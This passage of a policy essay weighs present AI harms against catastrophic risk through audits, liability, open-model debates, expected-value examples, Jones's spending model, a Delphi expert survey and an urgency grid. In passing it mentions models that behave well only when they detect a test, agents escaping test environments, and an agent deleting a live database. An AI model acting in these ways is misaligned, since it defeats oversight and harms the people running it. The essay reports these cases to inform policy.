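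Several measures would help with both concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, outside audits, liability, transparency rules and whistleblower protections. They say all of these could later help prevent catastrophes.

| Measure | Example with a present harm | Example with a possible catastrophe | Main weakness |
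| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits | An auditor finds that a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants | An auditor finds that a model behaves well only when it detects a test | Auditors may miss what they don't look for |
| Incident reporting | A company reports a chatbot that encouraged self-harm | A company reports agents that broke out of a test | A company can't report what it hasn't noticed |
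| Liability | A court orders a company to pay a victim | An insurer demands stricter controls before it covers a developer | Nobody can sue after an extinction |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee reveals the use of pirated books | An employee reveals skipped safety tests | Staff may not know about the problem |

The two concerns overlap more in their institutions than in the work itself. Checking lending software for discrimination requires statistics on applicants, while looking for hidden goals in a model requires access to its internals. If a law requires audits only for bias, the auditors may learn nothing about whether anyone can keep control of the system. Still, the government would then have staff, legal powers and a list of companies to inspect, and could add new tests later.

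Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, but no company could pay for the deaths of millions, and after an extinction there would be no court. A developer that expects to go bankrupt in any large disaster has little financial reason to treat one that kills everyone as worse than one that kills ten thousand people. Compulsory insurance, or penalties for near misses, would make the company pay some of that cost earlier, while it still can.

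Trippenbach and colleagues warn that action on present harms could be limited to symbolic measures, such as age limits on chatbots, which calm the public without building anything that would also help with catastrophic risk. They say the benefits for catastrophic risk depend on campaigners and officials deliberately connecting the two concerns.

### Where the two concerns conflict

The two concerns conflict most clearly over open models, which anyone can download, examine, change and run without the developer's permission. Someone who fears that a future model could help make a weapon, or escape human control, has good reason to want such releases restricted, because they can't be undone. Richards and colleagues object that restrictions could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. University researchers would depend on the companies for access, and small businesses would have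 fewer alternatives to the largest suppliers.

Present harms can be a reason to restrict open models as well as to keep them available, though. People who make sexual deepfakes use downloadable image generators because they can remove the safeguards. A restriction might therefore help protect a schoolgirl from classmates who would make deepfakes of her, but also make a local newspaper more dependent on OpenAI. Regulators could reduce this conflict by restricting only models that a specific test shows to be dangerous, but people who distrust such tests would want restrictions earlier.

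Safety rules can also increase the power of the companies they regulate. Suppose that testing and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half of revenue for a company with $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California did. But Sara Hooker pointed out that exemptions based on computation become less reliable as small models improve.

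The two concerns also conflict over secrecy. Details of how to misuse a model, or how to build a more capable one, may be dangerous to publish, so officials who worry about catastrophe may prefer confidential reports. People harmed by a system usually need disclosure, because a rejected job applicant can't challenge a decision she knows nothing about. METR's assessment of Anthropic, with most of its strongest evidence removed, shows how little the public sees when a company decides what is sensitive. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru objected in a CNN interview to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security, because she worried that officials could then take decisions about AI out of public debate.

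The two concerns also conflict over what safety research is for. Alignment makes AI do what the people in charge of it intend, and some present harms come from AI that does that. The Nation gives the example of Lavender, an AI tool. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used it to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Better alignment would not help the people on such a list and could make the tool more useful to its operators. Helping those people would require limits on what people may do with AI.

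Some people who work on existential risk make the opposite complaint to the distraction claim. They say arguments over biased or censored chatbots have made many American conservatives distrust the word "safety", and that these conservatives then refuse to hear about worse dangers. Hoes and Gilardi's published results don't settle this, because they are mainly about how talk of extinction affects worry about present harms.

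### The politics of September 2026

The two camps of 2023 became less clearly divided after Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Other leading companies backed Amodei's call, though they and Anthropic had raced each other for years.

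President Trump refused to impose limits on AI. According to Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026), he called the AI apocalypse a "hoax", wrote that a strong and smart president was all the regulation AI needed, and argued that restraint would only help China. The Nation reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it.

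Left-wing critics have made almost the same accusation for years, but they want the opposite remedy. Gebru uses it to demand that governments enforce existing laws, whereas Sacks uses it to oppose new restrictions. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said on 1 October that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were marketing their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing law.

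The left is divided too. In mid-September, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) urged readers of *The Nation* to take the reports of AI's destructive power seriously and called for aggressive regulation. The magazine also published the article about Lavender, which argues that speculation about runaway machines helps people avoid thinking about obedient ones. Marcus, who signed the 2023 call for a pause, complained in September that the constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse.

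A slowdown could unite the two groups, since it would give courts time to decide on copyright and schools time to adapt to chatbots. But if the leading companies coordinate the slowdown themselves, it could also protect their lead. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, and a government that grants them an exception has to decide what to ask for in return.

### Do AI companies gain from talk of doom?

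Warnings that a product is powerful enough to end the world can also advertise it to investors and customers, and expensive rules can keep smaller competitors out. Both effects are plausible, but neither shows that the warnings are insincere. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Coxon gave up his job. Philosophers and independent researchers had warned about superintelligence long before companies could sell chatbots.

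Some of the accusations also conflict with each other. A company that wants heavy regulation to shut out competitors can't gain much from no regulation. A company could gain from light, voluntary rules that it helped write, and Gebru's criticism fits this case best. A company can also support action against extinction at little expense while it fights claims that would cost it money now. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the company has since argued in court that it owes publishers nothing for training on their articles.

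A company's motives are weak evidence about the size of the danger, because a warning can be both profitable and true. Motives matter more when deciding who should write the rules. A government that suspects self-interest can require audits by people the company didn't choose, make the main results public, and leave victims free to sue under existing law. A company that believes its own warnings has little reason to oppose the audits.

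## How should the expected pace of AI change the division of effort?

Expecting faster AI progress is a reason to put more effort into preventing catastrophe, but rarely a reason to put all of it there. A project's value depends more on how well it works than on whether powerful AI is five or thirty years away. The expected pace matters most for choosing what kind of work to do on present harms and on existential risk.

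### The next unit of effort

Someone with a year of work or a million dollars to give needs to know how much good it would do if spent on each problem, though people usually argue about which problem is worse. Extinction would be far worse than any amount of fraud. But if the best safety researchers already have all the money they can use, another million may do more good if it goes to helping fraud victims.

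A career-advice nonprofit has a method for such comparisons. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* rates problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness, and then considers how well the work suits the person. The first three factors multiply:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

- Scale is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem.
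- Solvability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar brings. An extra $1 million adds 10% to a field with $10 million a year, but only 0.1% to a field with $1 billion.

Solvability is usually the hardest factor to estimate. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources devoted to a problem might reduce the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow. Neglectedness is a good sign if the first people in a field do the most useful work, but a field can also be empty because nobody knows how to make progress, which is a bad sign.

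The three factors don't account for when the chance to act will pass. Testing a model is worth much less once anyone can download it. Present harms have deadlines too. The courts now deciding whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use may set the terms between authors and developers for many years, and a graduate who can't find a first job can't wait a decade for help.

### A worked example

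All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose dangerous AI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does. A safety program would cut that second risk by 1% of its size, from 5% to 4.95%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.60 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 8.2 billion = about 2.5 million

Someone who expects slower progress might put the chance of arrival at 15%. The same program then saves about 0.6 million expected lives, a quarter as many.

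The expected number of lives saved is an average over all possible outcomes. Even on the faster forecast, the program has only a 0.03% chance of preventing extinction, and otherwise it saves nobody.

The program's effect is much more uncertain than the chance of arrival. On the faster forecast, the program would save about 25,000 expected lives if it cut the risk by 0.01% instead of 1%, and 25 million if it cut the risk by 10%. Both guesses are plausible for research that nobody has yet tried, and they differ by a factor of 1,000. The program could even increase the risk if its research also helped companies build dangerous AI sooner. A donor may therefore gain more from finding out whether a project works than from refining a forecast.

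The difference between the forecasts also shrinks after the first ten years, because slower progress postpones some of the danger. In the table, the program is assumed to be half as effective against AI that arrives later.

| | Faster forecast | Slower forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI arrives within ten years | 60% | 15% |
| It arrives later | 30% | 45% |
| It never arrives | 10% | 40% |
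| Expected lives saved from early arrival | 2.5 million | 0.6 million |
| Expected lives saved from later arrival | 0.6 million | 0.9 million |
| Total | 3.1 million | 1.5 million |

The program is now worth twice as much on the faster forecast, not four times as much.

Even a fourfold change in the value of work on existential risk wouldn't justify moving a whole budget. Suppose each doubling of spending on a concern brings the same additional benefit, and that this benefit is four times as large for existential risk as for present harms. The best division is then 80% for existential risk and 20% for present harms. If a slower forecast cuts the value of work on existential risk to a quarter of what it was, the best division becomes 50% each. The shift would be smaller if returns diminished faster, and larger if they barely diminished.

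For an individual, skill can matter more than the forecast. A copyright lawyer who would be ten times as effective in court as in a safety laboratory should probably stay in law even if her estimate of the danger quadruples.

### How much should a society spend?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what a whole society should spend, counting only people alive now. His model treats society as one person who divides her income between consumption and safety. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. Spending x on safety lowers the chance of extinction to

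δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, and φ is the share of that risk that money can remove. The number α sets how effective the money is. Each further dollar removes less risk than the last.

Society should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do as much good as consumption. At that point,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in that spending, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. If η is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, which would justify spending nearly 2% of GDP on safety.

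For his full calculation, Jones assumes a 1% risk after ten years, half of which money can remove. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
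| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

The timing of the danger has a fairly small effect. Moving it from 5 years away to 20 lowers annual spending by about two-fifths, but total spending rises from about 85% of one year's GDP to about 200%, because society pays for longer. But Jones keeps the size of the risk the same in both cases, and someone who expects slow progress may also think the danger is less likely ever to come.

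Solving Jones's equation with the risks from the worked example shows the effect of that second belief. A 60% chance of arrival and a 5% chance of catastrophe given arrival make a risk of 3%, for which the best spending is about 27% of GDP. With a 15% chance of arrival, the risk is 0.75% and the best spending is about 13%. This fourfold drop in risk only halves the best spending, but spending falls much faster when the risk is already low. A fourfold drop from Jones's baseline risk of 1% to 0.25% lowers the best spending from 15.8% of GDP to about 0.6%.

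If the risk is low enough, society should spend nothing on reducing it, because even the first dollar would do less good than if it were consumed. Jones approximates this condition by multiplying three numbers: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of the lives at stake as a fraction of annual income. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The best amount to spend is zero if the product falls below 1, which would happen if the money were one-fifth as effective.

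Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges, including 0% to 2% for the risk. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The weakest assumption is again about how effective the money would be. At the baseline, cutting the risk by 1% of its size, as the program in the worked example does, would cost about 0.3% of American GDP, or roughly $90 billion, every year for ten years. Jones has no data on what safety spending achieves, and he doesn't show that the field could absorb such sums. He makes a comparison with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those infected and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of GDP. But people knew that staying home would slow the spread of Covid-19,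 while no one knows of an equally dependable way to make advanced AI safe.

Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give an exact figure for safety spending, but that it should be "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. His model weighs safety against consumption, not against help for illustrators or fraud victims, so it gives no reason to divert money from that help. One of his ideas is to tax the chips AI companies use and spend the revenue on safety research.

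### What 272 experts rated highest

The worked example and Jones's model both need someone to supply a probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

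The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years, rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

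| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with practical efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | below 3.44 | above 10% | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" include an AI's ability to deceive people, develop weapons, and spread copies of itself. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI spreads by accident, while deliberate disinformation is a separate category.

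Dangerous capabilities have only a slightly higher average severity than false information, but they are clearly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The average hides extreme outcomes because each severity level covers far more harm than the one below. A risk equally likely to reach level 3 or level 4 averages 3.5, and so does a risk with a 75% chance of level 3 and a 25% chance of level 5. Yet level 3 means fewer than 100 deaths, and level 5 means more than a million. Someone who cares mainly about extinction should therefore look at the chance of catastrophe, while someone who cares about likely damage in the next few years has good reason to take false information almost as seriously as dangerous capabilities.

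But a catastrophe on this scale can be far from extinction, and the thresholds for different kinds of harm don't match. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. So an expert who expects huge losses from cybercrime can give the same answer as one who expects a deadly pandemic. In tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, forecasters estimated the probability of one by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%.

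The experts also may not have been well calibrated. They were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered for the study, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. When each expert could choose three top concerns from the whole list, only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 24% chose the concentration of power, the second most common.

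The fall in risk between the two scenarios is more useful for dividing effort than the ranking. Practical efforts lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and racing between developers, with the latter falling from about 17% to 7%. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what the efforts would cost or which ones would work, and they warn that the largest risks may have fallen most because they had the most room to fall.

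### Objections to counting expected lives

Critics can point out that the probabilities in these calculations are invented. Multiplying three guesses produces another guess, however precise it looks. If Thorstad is right that the published arguments don't establish that AI will seek catastrophic power, a figure such as 5% may reflect little more than the mood of the people who discuss it. Jones's simulations don't remove this problem. His range of 0% to 2% averages 1%, so it barely represents the view of a reader who thinks the risk is one in 100,000.

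The best reply is that refusing to name a number doesn't avoid the judgment. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger is negligible or spending is useless. Writing the guesses down at least shows which of them matter. In the worked example, the guess about the program's effect matters most, so a small trial may be worth more than another survey about extinction. Ranges also help, because a project that looks good at both a 0.1% and a 10% risk doesn't depend on settling the argument. A project that looks good only at 10% should be cheap or easy to stop.

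A related objection is that vast losses can outweigh every other consideration, however small the chance of preventing them. On the faster forecast, a program that cut the chance of catastrophe by one part in a million would save 246 expected lives, so it would rank above a program certain to save 200 people. But nobody can tell a program with an effect that small from one with no effect. Including future generations makes the problem worse, because with trillions of possible people counted, almost any slight chance of preventing catastrophe can look more valuable than helping anyone alive.

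One reply is to leave future people out of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, observe that a leading argument from the value of the far future would justify preventing catastrophe even if this placed extreme burdens on people alive now. They conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on that argument. But they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for safety rules, supports spending much more on preventing catastrophe than governments do now. Leaving out future people also avoids a philosophical dispute over whether adding happy people makes the world better.

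Calling the danger itself tiny is also misleading if its probability is a few percent. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. People insure their houses against much less likely losses. This argument is weaker for a single project, whose chance of preventing a catastrophe may be minute. A donor can reasonably ask such a project for evidence of smaller successes along the way, such as a test that catches a model behaving dangerously.

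Many harms can't be measured in lives or dollars. The harm to a girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude image of her isn't a fraction of a death, and nobody knows how many deaths would be as bad as the loss of free elections. A count of deaths would also leave out much of what extinction would destroy, including every language, friendship and work of art. Saeri and colleagues face the difficulty of comparing such harms when they put mass deaths and a total surveillance state at the same level. They say that any such comparison requires difficult judgments, and that their categories left out harm to animals and possible harm to AI systems. A council that has to fund either a support service for victims or a monitoring program can choose without a common unit by setting a minimum standard of help for victims and using expected value only for the rest of the budget.

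The strongest case for addressing present harms is that people who were wronged are owed a remedy, however large or small the total harm. An author whose book a company took from a pirate library has a claim against that company, even if the same money could save more expected lives elsewhere. Courts don't usually cancel debts for that reason. Many people find expected-value reasoning cold because it treats repairing a wrong as one good use of money among many.

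But the author's claim is against the company, so paying her needn't take anything from safety research. Similarly, the experts in the Delphi study thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but general-purpose AI developers and governments were the most responsible for reducing them. Helping victims does still compete with safety research when they need public lawyers, investigators or support services, which have limited budgets. The idea of a wrong can also support work on existential risk. If a company knowingly exposes everyone to a serious chance of death without their consent, it arguably wrongs them even if nothing happens, as a drunk driver wrongs people he doesn't hit.

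### Work for a fast or slow future

The expected pace of AI most clearly affects the choice between quick and slow work. An emergency plan that will be out of date in ten years helps only if dangerous AI arrives before then, while basic research that takes ten years helps only if dangerous AI arrives later. In the worked example, arrival within ten years is twice as likely as later arrival on the faster forecast, and a third as likely on the slower one. Switching forecasts therefore changes the relative value of these two kinds of work sixfold, while the value of the safety program as a whole changes twofold.

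If powerful AI may arrive within a few years, useful work has to fit the companies, laws and technical methods that already exist. A new university course in AI safety, for example, would probably produce its first graduates too late. Companies can test models for dangerous abilities before using them internally, protect the model files from theft, and monitor agents closely enough to stop them. Governments can decide in advance who may order a shutdown, how officials will reach the people running the system, and what hospitals and power companies will do if the system has already caused damage.

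If there are twenty or thirty years to prepare, the same course could be one of the best investments. Researchers could work on theories of alignment that have no immediate use. Governments could build regulators with their own technical staff, and countries could negotiate treaties and work out how to verify them. Money spent on a detailed emergency plan for today's models would mostly be wasted, because the models, the companies and perhaps the training methods would have changed.

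How to address present harms also depends on the pace of AI progress. If AI may soon replace many office workers, governments need unemployment benefits that can expand within weeks. Apprenticeships and better training for beginners have time to work if the effects spread over decades. Faster progress increases the danger of mass unemployment as well as existential risk, so it doesn't by itself justify moving money from support for workers to safety research.

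There is a case for giving the fast scenario more weight than its probability suggests. Only people working now can help if the danger is three years away, whereas if it is thirty years away, later researchers will probably have more money and will know what the dangerous systems look like. But three years may be too short for a new project to achieve anything, so the case is stronger for people who already have the right skills and access than for people who would have to start from nothing.

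Some measures are worth taking whichever forecast is right. In their joint essay, Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team support transparency from developers, independent audits, and governments able to track what AI can do. These measures would be a small burden compared with a long halt in development, and most would help against ordinary failures too.

Governments can also make a burdensome measure conditional on evidence. For example, a law could require outside approval for new training runs only after auditors find that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research. Legislators then don't have to agree on a date, and the rule imposes almost no burden if progress is slow. But the evidence may come late, especially if the company is already using a more capable model that the auditors haven't seen.

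### Urgency and consequence

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), led by researchers in China and Britain, offers a grid for sorting risks without estimating probabilities. The grid places each situation on two scales. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it. The table gives the response to each combination, with an example.

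| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Fairly local | Respond quickly and stop the harm from spreading | Phone scams with cloned voices |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Monitor for years and adjust early | Fewer first jobs for young workers |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release, restrict or delay use, and keep ways to intervene | A model that could help make a biological weapon |
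| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time | A chatbot that misstates a shop's return policy |

The grid avoids treating present harms and existential risk as two competing blocks. Scams and lost entry-level jobs are both present harms, but a bank can block a suspicious payment today, while the effect on careers may take years to measure. Gradual harm is also easy to miss. In an experiment that the World Internet Conference cites, nearly 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics, some with an AI tutor that could give the answers. Those students did better in practice, but once they lost access to the tutor, they scored about 17% lower on exams than students who hadn't used AI. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the tutor was helping.

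Better forecasts can move a risk from one row to another. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through offices can put job losses in the second row and wait for several years of employment data. If they instead expect AI to do most office work by 2029, they have to treat job losses as urgent, because many of the jobs may be gone by the time the data are clear. Better safeguards can move a risk in the other direction. After an AI agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, the coding platform separated live databases from those used in development, which should make a similar mistake much easier to correct.

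The grid doesn't show how to divide a budget, though. The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences, so two officials can put the same risk in different rows. The grid also leaves out cost and the chance that a response will work. A risk with terrible consequences belongs in the third row even if nobody knows how to reduce it, so an official with one more investigator may do more good by assigning her to phone scams.

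The grid is more useful for finding gaps in a country's preparations. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses. A reporting system would record both cloned-voice scams and agents that escaped from their test environments. It could start small and would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in three years or thirty.
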